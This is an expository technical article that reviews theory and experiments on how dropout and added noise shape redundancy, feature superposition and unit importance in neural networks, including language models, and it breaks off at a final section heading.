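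A network is equalized if all its units have the same importance. Every global optimum of the dropout loss is provably equalized, and if both layers share the same weights, so is every local minimum, however small the dropout rate. In simulations of networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, the differences in importance shrank steadily toward zero, and did so faster at higher dropout rates.

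The smallest possible total importance depends on M. Any matrix splits into components, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output, with the directions perpendicular to one another. The strengths of these components are the singular values of M, and their sum is the nuclear norm, written ‖M‖*. The total importance can't be less than this sum, and the best equalized network reaches it. The lowest penalty for a given M is therefore

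(λ/*r*)‖M‖*².

Suppose two units carry components of strength 3 and 0.8 at a dropout rate of 0.5, so λ is 1. With one component per unit, the penalty is 3² + 0.8² = 9.64. Rotating the units by 45 degrees divides the total importance of 3.8 equally between them, and the penalty falls to 2 × 1.9² = 7.22. Each unit now responds to both components, although there are enough units for each component to have its own. The code has become distributed but not redundant, because recovering the two components exactly still takes both units.

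### Which components survive

The network can also reduce the penalty by changing M. Let tᵢ be the strength of a component in the target and sᵢ its strength in the network. The best strengths minimize

Σ(tᵢ − sᵢ)² + (λ/*r*)(Σsᵢ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives sᵢ = tᵢ − (λ/*r*)S, where S is the total strength of the surviving components. Every surviving component loses the same amount, and any component weaker than that amount shrinks to zero.

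Suppose again that the target strengths are 3 and 0.8 and the dropout rate is 0.5. If two hidden units kept both components, the total strength S would satisfy S = 3.8 − S, so S would be 1.9 and each component would lose 0.95. That loss is larger than the weaker component's target strength of 0.8, so the weaker component disappears. The strength of the remaining component then satisfies s = 3 − s/2, which gives s = 2. Both units carry only this component, each with an importance of 1, so they form a repetition code. With 20 units, S = 3.8 − S/10, so S is about 3.45 and both components survive.

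| Hidden units | Amount subtracted | Stronger component (target 3) | Weaker component (target 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 2.37 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 2.83 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 2.98 | 0.78 |

Dropout thus removes weak components and spreads the remaining strength evenly among the units. Which components it removes depends on the dropout rate as well as the width. At rates below about 0.42, the weaker component would survive even with two units.

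Units can be equally important without each carrying every component. If the surviving strengths were in a ratio of 4 to 1, a network with 20 units could assign 16 to the stronger component and four to the weaker one. Every unit would have the same importance and the penalty would be as low as possible, yet no unit would be polysemantic. A code that mixed both components in all 20 units would have the same loss. Doi and Lewicki's model of the retina had the same ambiguity.

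### Deeper linear networks

*On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Mianjy and Arora, 2019) extended the analysis to linear networks with any number of hidden layers and to correlated inputs. When inputs are correlated, a component's strength depends on how much it changes the output on typical inputs, so a component that responds to a rarely active input direction counts as weak even if its weights are large.

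In a deep network, a single number ν replaces λ/*r*. For hidden layers with d₁, d₂, … units, their formula is equivalent to

ν = (1 + λ/d₁)(1 + λ/d₂)… − 1.

The penalty therefore grows with the dropout rate and the depth, and shrinks with the width. At a dropout rate of 0.5, one hidden layer of 20 units gives ν = 0.05, and ten such layers give 0.63. Ten layers of 1,000 units give only 0.01.

The results for deep networks are less complete. Mianjy and Arora show that the penalty is at least ν times the squared nuclear norm, and that only equalized networks reach this minimum. But it isn't clear that a deep network can always be equalized without changing what it computes. They solve the problem fully when the strongest component is at least 1 + 1/ν times as strong as the next, in which case the best network keeps only the strongest component. The required ratio is 2.6 for the ten layers of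 20 units and 21 for the single layer.

They also connect the penalty to the original argument about partners. The penalty is the variance of the output across the random smaller networks that dropout creates, so minimizing it favors networks whose parts give similar outputs. A linear network can achieve this with units that are copies of one another, the solution that Srivastava and colleagues had dismissed.

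### How much information can survive many dropout layers

Copying looks much worse when a layer has a lot of information to hold. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) compares codes by how much information gets through a series of layers with dropout. Let C be the capacity of a layer without dropout, D the dropout rate and N the number of dropout layers. A dense code, which uses all the capacity and repeats nothing, loses a fraction D of its remaining information at each layer, so C(1 − D)ᴺ is left after N layers. An error-correcting code can preserve about C(1 − D) through all N layers.

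In a small example of such a code, nine units hold nine numbers and a tenth holds their sum. If one unit drops out, the next layer can compute the missing value from the other nine and write all ten values again, so losses don't accumulate. But at a dropout rate of 0.1, two or more of the ten units drop out 26 percent of the time, and the code fails. A code that is reliable and still uses nearly 90 percent of the capacity has to spread its checks over many more units.

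The table gives the share of C that survives at a dropout rate of 0.1. In the copying code, two units hold each value, and every layer restores a missing copy from the surviving one.

| Code | After 1 dropout layer | After 12 dropout layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 90% | 28% |
| Two copies of everything | 50% | 44% |
| Error-correcting | 90% | 90% |

After 12 layers, two copies preserve more information than a dense code but only about half as much as an error-correcting code. This supports Srivastava and colleagues' objection to copying, at least for a layer that is nearly full. A network that sorts images into ten categories needs only about 3.3 bits to specify the category, so its last layers may have plenty of room for copies.

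Marshall and Kirchner prove the C(1 − D) limit for a single layer of independent units that drop out independently. They assume that the units have high precision and that zero always marks a missing value. Reserving zero reduces capacity only slightly when a unit has many possible values. A unit with 256 levels still has 255, or 7.99 of its 8 bits, but a unit with two levels has only one left and can't transmit anything.

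In trained networks with ReLU units, a zero output doesn't show that a unit was dropped, because inactive units also output zero. Tetelman (2020), in *On Compression Principle and Bayesian Optimization for Neural Networks*, calculated the information lost for a unit that is on half the time. The unit transmits 0.31 bits at a dropout rate of 0.5 and 0.76 bits at a rate of 0.1, compared with 0.5 and 0.9 bits under the erasure formula.

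To stay at the capacity limit across many layers, each layer must also correct the previous layer's errors while doing the other computation the task needs. The capacity argument shows that a better code than copying exists, but not that gradient descent finds it.

### Nonlinear networks and noisy labels

The linear theory describes the best weights for a known target. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) instead describes how a nonlinear network with one hidden layer learns from noisy labels. In its model, a fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs, noise corrupts the labels, and a "student" network learns from a stream of new examples. The equations are exact when the number of inputs is very large, and they closely matched a simulation with 50,000 inputs.

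In the simplest case, the teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. Each student unit's weights have a part that points along the teacher's weights and a remainder that comes from noise. The student adds its two units together, so the remainders partly cancel if they differ. Without dropout, the two units train on the same examples and pick up similar noise. Dropout makes the remainders differ more, because each unit then trains on some examples that the other misses.

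If the student starts with all weights at zero, Mori and Mignacco's equations for early training predict that the correlation between the two remainders equals the keep rate. Dropping half the units therefore reduces the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Averaging the two units then cuts the noise variance by a quarter, whereas without dropout it has no effect. Dropout leaves the signal common to both units, so averaging preserves it.

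Dropout also gives each unit fewer updates, so the unit aligns less well with the teacher. The best dropout rate balances this drawback against dropout's benefit, and it rises with the amount of label noise. Without label noise, it is close to zero in the main example. Early in training, dropout is unnecessary if the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is well chosen. Part of dropout's benefit in this model therefore comes from compensating for updates that are too large.

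If the teacher has several hidden units, the student's units at first align equally with all of them. At low learning rates, the student units then have identical weights. Without dropout, this state is unstable, and small differences between the student units grow until each specializes in one teacher unit. Mori and Mignacco analyzed the case where both networks have the same number of hidden units and the learning rate is low. In that case, enough dropout makes the state stable, so the student units never specialize.

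Whether failing to specialize is harmful depends on how noisy the labels are. In their simulations of the smaller student, which has two units, little or no dropout worked best when the labels were nearly clean. With very noisy labels, a network that dropped 30 percent of its units and never specialized had lower error than one that dropped 4 percent and specialized.

### Why the penalty fades in wide networks

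Mori and Mignacco's student networks have few hidden units, but practical networks often have thousands per layer. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) worked out which of dropout's effects remain as the width grows. They separate three effects. The first, propagation noise, is the random change in the network's output. The second is the penalty, which arises because training uses the same random choice of units to compute both the output and the update. The third is random gradient masking, which means that only the surviving units get updated, with larger steps to compensate.

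In their network, the output is an average over *n* hidden units, so each unit contributes about 1/*n* of it. At a fixed dropout rate, the propagation noise averages out as *n* grows, and the penalty becomes negligible. The masking remains, because each unit still either gets an update or doesn't. Other combinations of learning rate and keep rate lead to different limits:

| Learning rate as the width grows | Keep rate as the width grows | What remains of dropout |
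|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Gradient masking |
| Shrinks in proportion to the keep rate | Shrinks more slowly than 1/width | Gradient masking |
| Shrinks faster than the keep rate | Fixed, or shrinks more slowly than 1/width | Nothing |
| Shrinks faster than 1/width | In proportion to 1/width | The penalty |
| In proportion to 1/width | In proportion to 1/width | All three effects |

The penalty remains only in the last two rows, where the expected number of active units doesn't change with the network's width. Chizat and colleagues say these cases need impractically small learning rates. They prove all the limits except the last, which they derive informally, and their proofs assume that each unit's output is bounded and smooth.

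Their experiment supports this. They trained a network with 4,000 hidden ReLU units to distinguish two kinds of handwritten digit. Masking only the updates worked almost as well as full dropout. Adding independent dropout when computing the output didn't improve performance and sometimes made it worse.

These results are compatible with the linear theory, where the factor λ/*r* also shrinks with width. Even with a tiny penalty, the optimal network is equalized, but a weaker penalty takes longer to equalize the units, and Chizat and colleagues' limits hold only for a fixed amount of training. Their network also starts with its output spread over all its units. Dropping a random half of thousands of small contributions and doubling the rest barely changes the sum, so the network doesn't have to learn to tolerate dropout.

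Gradient masking leaves units out of the updates but not out of the network's output, so, unlike dropout, it doesn't reward a code that works when units are missing. It can still make units' errors more independent. At the start of training in Mori and Mignacco's model, the student's output is close to zero whichever units are active, so masking the updates has the same effect as dropout. The fall in the correlation between the two units' errors must therefore come from this masking.

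In *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets*, Maass and Chizat (2026) extended the result to deep networks in which each layer adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer's residual stream. Their framework includes attention layers. For a fixed dropout rate and amount of training, the difference between dropout and gradient masking disappears as depth grows, whether or not width also grows. The same holds when dropout removes whole layers, although the bound on the difference then shrinks only as the inverse square root of depth, regardless of width.

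The proof assumes that a layer's output changes smoothly and at a limited rate as its weights and inputs change. This assumption excludes standard MLP layers, although Maass and Chizat expect that a more technical proof could cover them. The bound also contains unknown constants, so it doesn't show whether a model with a few dozen layers is close to the limit.

Both limits also require every unit's contribution to be small. Even in a wide layer, a single strong unit can carry a feature, and dropping that unit removes the whole feature. In the linear formula, a unit with an importance of 1 adds λ to the loss whether the layer has 20 units or 20,000. Width weakens the penalty only for features that the network has already spread across many units, so the pressure to spread remains strongest for features that depend on a few units.

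## What dropout does in trained networks

The theory predicts that dropout increases redundancy most in narrow layers, where each unit makes a large contribution. Narrow layers are also the easiest to study, because information measures quickly become impractical to compute as the number of units grows. Several of the clearest experiments use layers of five or ten units, and in these dropout makes networks less dependent on single units. The evidence from wide layers is more limited, and some of it suggests the opposite.

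### Logic gates in layers of ten units

Proca and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units on COPY and XOR, at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Each network receives two bits. The correct output in COPY is the first bit, while in XOR it depends on both. For every pair of units in a layer, the researchers split the information the pair gives about the next layer into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, then averaged each part over the pairs.

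Dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. In the COPY networks, the input bits supplied smaller amounts of both redundant and synergistic information as the dropout rate rose, which Proca and colleagues attribute to the networks no longer using the irrelevant bit. The XOR networks continued to use their irrelevant bit. Proca and colleagues suggest that irrelevant inputs are riskier under dropout because the unit that counteracts such an input may drop out. The linear theory also predicts that dropout removes what contributes little and duplicates the rest.

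They then lesioned the trained networks by setting units to zero one after another, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Each unit's score was its average synergy with the other units in its layer. Removing the most synergistic units did more damage, especially in the XOR networks. Dropout helped both kinds of network tolerate losing more of their least synergistic units. When the most synergistic units were removed first, COPY networks trained with dropout were unharmed until more than half the units were gone, but XOR networks still degraded quickly.

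Proca and colleagues attribute this fragility to the task, since XOR requires a network to combine its inputs. But a network can combine its inputs and still have backup units. Suppose one unit is on when only the first bit is 1, and another is on when only the second bit is 1. Each unit alone gives 0.31 bits about the answer and the two together give 1 bit, so at least 0.38 bits must be synergistic if no part can be negative. Ten units could hold five copies of each detector, and a layer that adds them up would still work after losing a few. Perhaps training didn't find this code, or perhaps it did and the order of removal hid its robustness. If the five copies of one detector had the highest synergy scores, they would all be removed first.

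### Robustness with few extra copies

A network can also become robust without storing many more copies. Gutknecht and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Three of the hidden layers had five units each, and every activation took one of eight levels. In some networks, they silenced one randomly chosen unit in one of these layers on every training pass. This removes as many units on average as a dropout rate of 0.2, but never two at once.

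With dropout, the layer's degree of vulnerability, *v*, fell about a hundredfold, while accuracy stayed at around 95 percent. The degree of redundancy, *r*, rose only moderately, and only in the first of the three layers. When Gutknecht and colleagues removed single units after training, test accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percent on average in the layers trained with dropout, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 percent in the standard networks.

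So the layers' protection came mostly from something other than whole copies, such as the matching code, in which any two units are enough to identify the digit. No single unit could hold a whole copy, because a unit with eight levels holds at most 3 bits and identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes about 3.3. Two units have enough capacity, which leaves a five-unit layer plenty of room for cross-checks.

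The lesion test was also easy for these networks because it removed only one unit, as their training had. Training never rewarded them for working with two units missing.

In the networks trained without dropout, a unit's own contribution to *v* predicted how much damage removing it would do, with a rank correlation of 0.72. More common measures of importance, such as the size of a unit's weights, mostly failed to predict the damage. The damage depended on the information that only that unit carried, and even a unit that carries a lot of information may carry none that the others lack.

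### Groups of units that work together

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, looked for groups of units whose joint state affects a network's output. They recorded only whether each unit was on or off, and treated the output as a function of that pattern. Any such function can be written as a weighted sum of parities, one for each possible group of units. A large weight on the parity of a group of three means that the output depends on the joint state of those three units.

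Duplicate units complicate the search because they can make a dependence on one unit look like a dependence on three. If two units always agree, their parity never changes, so adding the pair to any group leaves the group's weight the same. Reing and colleagues therefore filter out groups that only repeat a simpler one and track the redundant units separately.

In an MNIST network, the groups of units read jointly shrank as the dropout rate rose, and the number of redundant units grew. Because of the smaller groups, Reing and colleagues describe the network with dropout as much less distributed. But a feature with several copies still involves many units, so the change is better described as a shift from synergistic to redundant codes.

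They also applied the method to a RoBERTa language model that classifies the emotion in a sentence. They altered units in the groups they had found, setting active units to zero and inactive ones to their average. On 32.4 percent of 6,400 sentences, altering at least one group changed the classification. Changes to different units could also offset each other. For one sentence, altering unit 700 alone changed the classification, but altering units 436, 700 and 744 together did not.

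### What an eigenspectrum shows about redundancy

Searching through groups of units takes a lot of computation in larger layers, so Marshall and Kirchner used a measure that takes less, the eigenspectrum. The first direction it uses is the one along which a layer's activations vary most across many inputs. Each later direction has the most remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The eigenspectrum lists the variances along these directions from largest to smallest, and these are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix.

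The eigenvalues fall steeply when the units repeat one another, because a few directions contain nearly all the variance, and they are equal when the units vary independently and equally. The four-unit codes for French text are the two extremes, with eigenvalues of 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the copy code and 0.25 four times for the parity code. A layer of nine independent numbers with variance 1 and a tenth unit holding their sum has one eigenvalue of 10, eight of 1, and one of 0. The zero eigenvalue marks a spare dimension, which allows the network to restore a missing value.

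The covariance spectrum can miss redundancy or suggest redundancy that isn't there. If two units hold independent random bits and a third holds their XOR, any one of the three can be computed from the other two, but the spectrum is flat because covariance only captures linear relationships. A unit that never changes adds a zero eigenvalue to the spectrum but doesn't duplicate information held by other units.

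In trained networks, the eigenvalues often fall roughly as a power law, with the *k*th eigenvalue proportional to *k* raised to a negative power α. If α is −1, the 50th eigenvalue is a fifth of the 10th, and if α is −2, it is a twenty-fifth. Marshall and Kirchner measured α in an image autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, at dropout rates from 0 to 80 percent. Higher rates generally produced steeper spectra. In the middle and late layers, the spectrum also developed a step, a sudden drop to small eigenvalues, which was more pronounced with more dropout.

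A sum check like the one in the ten-unit example produces such a step. The steps in the trained network were more gradual, and Marshall and Kirchner didn't identify the code behind them. They also describe the basic setup both as a network trained on the ImageNet dataset without dropout and as one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with a dropout rate of 0.2. The exact values of α therefore deserve less weight than the trend.

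Their capacity argument left open whether gradient descent can find an error-correcting code. To test this, they trained a very deep network to preserve its input despite dropout, and estimated the mutual information between the input and each layer. In a dense code, this information would decay exponentially with depth, but in the trained network it did not. So training can find some form of error correction, at least when preserving information is the only task.

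### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

In superposition, a layer can represent more features than it has independent directions, so neither a spectrum nor a count of copies shows how many features there are. Bereska and colleagues estimate that number with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the activations by adding up fixed directions, each weighted by one of the numbers. A penalty on the total size of the numbers keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Each position in the list estimates one feature.

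Simply counting the positions would give a rarely used feature the same weight as a common one. Bereska and colleagues instead add up each feature's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives its share *pᵢ*. From the shares they compute the entropy *H* and the number of effective features *F*:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and F = eᴴ.

Four features with equal shares give *F* = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, *F* is about 2.6. *F* depends on the sparse autoencoder's size and penalty strength, so it is more reliable for comparing networks under identical settings than as an absolute count. In toy models where the true features were known, *F* correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

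Dropout was tested in simple networks with 16, 32, 64 or 128 hidden units, trained on three tasks that each required computing the parity of four bits. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50 percent. Narrow networks lost features sharply, while wider ones were less sensitive to dropout.

Bereska and colleagues propose that dropout forces each feature to occupy several units, which leaves room for fewer features, so the network loses the less essential ones. This fits the linear theory, where a network with two hidden units loses its weaker component and one with 20 keeps it. But they didn't measure how many units each feature occupied. Accuracy fell along with *F*, so some features may be missing because the network never learned the task. At a dropout rate of 0.9, a layer of 16 units has fewer than two active units on average.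 *F* can also fall when the shares become less equal, even if no feature is lost.

The toy-model study *Superposition and Dropout* controls for poor performance. It uses the small autoencoder in which Anthropic researchers had demonstrated superposition. A layer with few units has to represent a larger number of features, and a ReLU readout reconstructs them. With two units and five sparse features, the model without dropout arranges the five feature directions in a regular pentagon. With dropout, it represents at most four of the features, in pairs. The two features in each pair share a single unit by taking opposite signs, which is the f₁ − f₂ code.

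Dropout here made the features line up with the units instead of spreading them out. When two features share a unit, losing that unit erases both and leaves the other pair intact. In the pentagon, losing a unit distorts nearly all five features. The dropout model also reconstructed its inputs less accurately, but a model trained without dropout and stopped at the same accuracy still had much more superposition, so lower accuracy can't explain the whole effect.

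The one exception was that dropout slightly increased superposition when features were dense (active on most inputs) and differed in importance. This also happened in a purely linear model. The equalization result may explain why, since mixing two components across two units lowers the dropout penalty if one is stronger than the other, as with strengths of 3 and 0.8. If both have strength 1, the penalty is 2λ whether or not the units mix them. Likewise, the increase in the toy model disappeared when all features were equally important.

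### Random subsets of a wide layer

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) report the contrary result in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They took image networks already trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories and tested how much of a layer another task needs. They kept a random subset of the units in the second-to-last layer and trained a new linear readout on it. They say a layer has diffused redundancy if many random subsets of its units do nearly as well as the whole layer.

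Their measure is the share of units they can discard while keeping a given fraction of the full layer's accuracy, here 90 percent. For ResNet50, a widely used image network with 2,048 units in this layer, the share depends heavily on the new task:

| New task | Share of units that ResNet50 can lose |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | 90% |
| Pet breeds, 37 classes | 90% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 50% |
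| Flower species, 102 classes | 20% |

Dropout should increase these shares if it spreads copies through the layer. Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, and another version with a penalty on correlations between units. The strength of this regularization had almost no effect on the results.

The layer's width made a large difference. When the layer had only eight units, the readout needed about 90 percent of them to come close to full accuracy. The researchers conjecture that wide layers naturally produce diffused redundancy, whatever the training method. Even networks trained to pack their most useful information into the first few units had this redundancy.

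### Do these results conflict?

Much of the disagreement arises because the measures count different things. The rows show three ways to use a layer of eight units. In the last row, each unit holds a different mixture of the same two features, so any two units are enough to recover both.

| Code | Units that supply a feature alone | Effective features | Features that a new readout recovers from four random units |
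|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features, one unit each | 1 | 8 | 50% |
| Four features, two copies each | 2 | 4 | 79% on average |
| Two features, mixed across all eight units | none | 2 | 100% |

If dropout moves a layer from the first code to the second, the number of copies doubles and the number of effective features halves. A sparse autoencoder represents a feature by one direction, no matter how many units carry it, so *F* doesn't count copies. The increase in redundancy that Proca and colleagues found can therefore be the same change as the decrease in features that Bereska and colleagues found.

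The last column should rise too, unless the layer already resembles the mixed code, in which case random subsets succeed with or without dropout. ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 could be an example. Nanda and colleagues found that a random subset containing more than a fifth of the layer's units did about as well as the same number of top principal components. We would expect this if the units are mixtures of the same few directions.

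A lack of room for improvement can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet50 could lose only 20 percent of its units on the flower task, and dropout still made almost no difference. One possible reason is that the flower task differs from the task the network was trained on. Dropout encourages copies of features that help sort the original thousand categories, and telling flower species apart may depend on weak features that dropout doesn't cause the network to copy.

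The other likely reason is width. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the factor λ/*r* in the linear penalty is 0.1 for ten units and about 0.0005 for 2,048. Bereska and colleagues similarly found that dropout had less effect in networks of 128 units than in networks of 16. Varying the dropout rate in the eight-unit version of ResNet50 would test this. If width is the reason, dropout should make a clear difference there.

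Nanda and colleagues retrained the readout for each subset of units, so their results show what information remains, while a lesion shows what the network can still use without retraining. Dropout could train later layers to work with units missing without changing how much information a random subset holds.

### Dropout in language models

Much of the field has stopped using dropout to train language models. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. Dropout was introduced in 2012 with a rate of 0.5. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used 0.1, and Meta's report on its LLaMA models (2023) doesn't mention dropout. The usual reason is that large models are now trained on each piece of text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorize accidental patterns and there is little overfitting for dropout to prevent.

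T5, from 2020, is the most recent large model on that list reported to use dropout. The list is short, and a report that doesn't mention dropout is weaker evidence against its use than one that rules it out. But Liu and colleagues also describe removing dropout as the general trend in large-scale pretraining. A study of redundancy in a current language model should therefore not assume that dropout is the cause.

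A dropout rate of 0.1 doesn't guarantee a steep spectrum. GPT-2 was trained at that rate, and Marshall and Kirchner found α above −1 in every layer of its largest version, GPT-2 XL. That is a slower decay than in their image network at high dropout rates, but text and images differ too much for a clean comparison.

Liu and colleagues compared models of the same architecture trained with and without dropout. They trained BERT-base, which predicts missing words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. They used dropout rates of 0 and 0.1 for BERT, and 0 and 0.3 for the main Pythia comparison. They also tried "early dropout", which switches dropout off after 35 percent of training.

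The models without dropout had lower prediction error on held-out text than those with it. They also scored higher on a grammar test and on answering questions about a passage, and slightly higher on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was also worse than no dropout. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3 but still made learning slower and less stable.

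Dropout affects wide models, but that doesn't mean it creates copies in them. Gradient masking, which remains even in very large networks, can slow learning without rewarding copies. The loss measurements aren't enough to distinguish this slowing from the effect of a reward for copies.

### Does dropout make facts harder to edit?

Editing is a less direct way to look for copies. Changing a fact in one place should be enough if the model stores it only there, but an edit may miss some copies if there are several. Liu and colleagues therefore tried to change facts in their BERT models. They took groups of sentences that express the same fact in different words, swapped the objects between facts of the same kind, and trained the model to give the new answers. They then tested it on wordings not used in the edit.

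They used two editing methods, MEND and ReFT. MEND trains a small extra network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a change to the model's weights that doesn't affect unrelated facts. ReFT leaves the weights unchanged and learns to adjust the activations at a few layers and token positions.

With enough pretraining, MEND succeeded significantly more often in the model without dropout, across five random seeds. ReFT worked about equally well in both. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the fact harder to change. They also say the copies might differ, so a model could give different answers when a question is reworded.

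The experiment doesn't count copies, so the hypothesis remains untested. The model without dropout was also the better language model, and a better model may generalize more easily from the training wordings of a new fact to the test wordings. A fact might also be stored in one place that is harder for MEND's weight changes to reach.

The ReFT result doesn't rule out copies either. Liu and colleagues applied ReFT at layers 4, 6, 8 and 11 of a 12-layer model, and layer 11 is close to the output. An adjustment there could override the combined result of all the copies without changing any of them.

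A lesion study could test the hypothesis more directly by comparing how many components each model can lose before it fails to recall a fact. Liu and colleagues avoided probes that corrupt or trace activations because earlier work had found that such probes give results that depend heavily on the input and are hard to localize.

A transformer's copies could also be in different layers, where the single-layer measures would not detect them. A commenter on *Superposition and Dropout* similarly predicted that dropout would reduce superposition within a component of a language model but add redundancy between components.

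### Facts can involve many units without dropout

Language models may not need dropout to distribute a fact across many units. In late-2026 work on individual units, Shone and Dunlap found that a fact usually depends on many units, and they traced facts through several paths made up of units that mostly represent related concepts. One of the models they examined was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original LLaMA report mentions no dropout, and if Meta also left it out of this later model, ordinary training is enough to distribute a fact.

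When a model has several paths to the right answer, each path might be able to produce it alone, as in a copy code. Alternatively, each might contribute only a little, so that the model fails only after losing enough of them. In either case, changing a few units would have little effect.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of units have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP units are as sparse a set of features as those a sparse autoencoder finds. A code whose units each have one clear function is easy to read, but it can still be redundant because two units can have the same function.

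Comparing an older model that used dropout with a newer one that didn't would not isolate the effect of dropout, because architecture matters too. Cammarata reports that almost none of the units in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret, and that ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99 or 100 percent with the same model size and training data. A fair test needs models that differ only in their dropout rate. Liu and colleagues have released such models, so researchers could use the test from inneratom-ai to count the units each version needs for its predictions. They could then lesion the same models to find out how many of those units have a backup.

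## Noise added to activations, weights and inputs

Additive noise has the same size whether a unit's activation is 1 or 100, so a network can make the noise harmless by increasing the activation and shrinking the weights applied to it. Larger activations don't protect a unit from dropout. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) added noise just before the second or third layer of a small image classifier. Training made the weights and biases of the earlier layers very large, which produced activations so large that the noise had little effect.

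A network that can make its activations larger relative to the noise does not need redundant copies. If activation size is limited, the best code depends on how the limit works.

### When copies help

Suppose *k* units carry the same signal and share a total signal power P, and each adds independent noise of variance σ². Each unit then has a signal of size √(P/*k*). A later layer that adds the units together receives a signal of size *k*√(P/*k*) = √(*k*P), which has power *k*P. The noise variances add up to *k*σ². The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

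*k*P/(*k*σ²) = P/σ²,

whatever *k* is. One strong unit does exactly as well as many weak ones. Copies pay only if each unit has its own limit, as in Doi and Lewicki's model of the retina. The table compares the two kinds of limit with dropout, for a noise variance of 1.

| Units carrying the signal | Signal-to-noise ratio, total power of 16 | Signal-to-noise ratio, power of 4 per unit | Signal-to-noise ratio, dropout at rate 0.5 |
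|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 64 | 16 |

Many networks have no hard limit on activations but penalize large ones. If the penalty is proportional to each unit's power, it depends only on the total power, however many units share it. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the activations, instead grows with the square root of each unit's power. One unit with power 16 has a penalty of 4, while sixteen units with power 1 have a total penalty of 16, so the penalty is lowest when one unit carries the whole signal. A hard limit on each unit favors spreading the signal across many units. Sigmoid units have such a limit because their output stays between 0 and 1, but ReLU units don't.

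### The penalty on sensitivity

Around 1990, in a forerunner of dropout, engineers trained networks with deliberate faults, such as missing units, so that hardware would keep working when parts failed. In 1991, Sietsma and Dow reported that adding fresh random noise to the inputs could also help a network generalize to new data. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that small input noise acts like a penalty on how sensitive the output is to the input.

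The argument is short for a network with one input x and one output y(x). If the noise ξ is small, the output is approximately

y(x + ξ) ≈ y + ξy′ + ½ξ²y″,

where y′ and y″ are the first and second derivatives. Let the noise have a mean of zero and variance η², and let *t* be the target. Averaging the squared error over the noise gives

(y − t)² + η²(y′)² + η²(y − t)y″.

The last term could be negative, which would make it a poor penalty. Bishop's main result is that it drops out. Without noise, the best output for an input is the average of the targets for that input, and small noise moves this best output only by an amount of order η². The average of y − t is therefore also of order η², and the whole term is of order η⁴. For a network with many inputs and outputs, this leaves

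expected loss ≈ ordinary loss + η² Σ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over all inputs and outputs and the penalty is an average over the data. The result requires small noise and a network flexible enough to come close to the average target.

Bishop derived a similar penalty for classification. For a sigmoid output unit, the penalty on the sensitivity of the unit's total input is about 25 times as large when the predicted probability is 0.5 as when it is 0.99. Noise in the inputs therefore matters most near the boundary between classes.

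In a linear network, where y = Mx, the penalty from input noise is η² times the sum of the squared entries of M. It doesn't depend on how the hidden units compute M, so a network with one hidden unit per component has the same penalty as one with a hundred copies of each. Input noise does favor averaging over inputs that carry the same information. If *k* pixels all show the same brightness, replacing a weight of 1 on one pixel with a weight of 1/*k* on each reduces the penalty from η² to η²/*k*. But this uses redundancy already in the data and doesn't add any to the hidden layer.

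Noise added to a hidden layer gives the same formula, with the activations in place of the inputs. Doubling the activations and halving the outgoing weights cuts this penalty to a quarter but leaves the dropout penalty unchanged.

Noise in the weights closes this way out. Take a linear network with a single input x, where unit *i* has incoming weight vᵢ and outgoing weight uᵢ. Independent noise of variance τ² in every weight adds

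τ²x² Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)

to the expected squared error, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. This is ordinary weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Larger incoming weights now increase the penalty directly, and the best network makes uᵢ and vᵢ equal in size. The penalty is then 2τ²x² Σ|uᵢvᵢ|, which stays the same if one unit's contribution is split among several. So additive weight noise limits the total strength of the units but doesn't favor copies.

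If the noise is instead proportional to each weight, the penalty for small noise is approximately 2τ²x² Σ(uᵢvᵢ)², which has the same form as the dropout penalty and is smallest when the units contribute equally. In these linear examples, disturbances that grow with the signal favor spreading it across units, but those of fixed size don't.

### Sparse codes from noisy inputs

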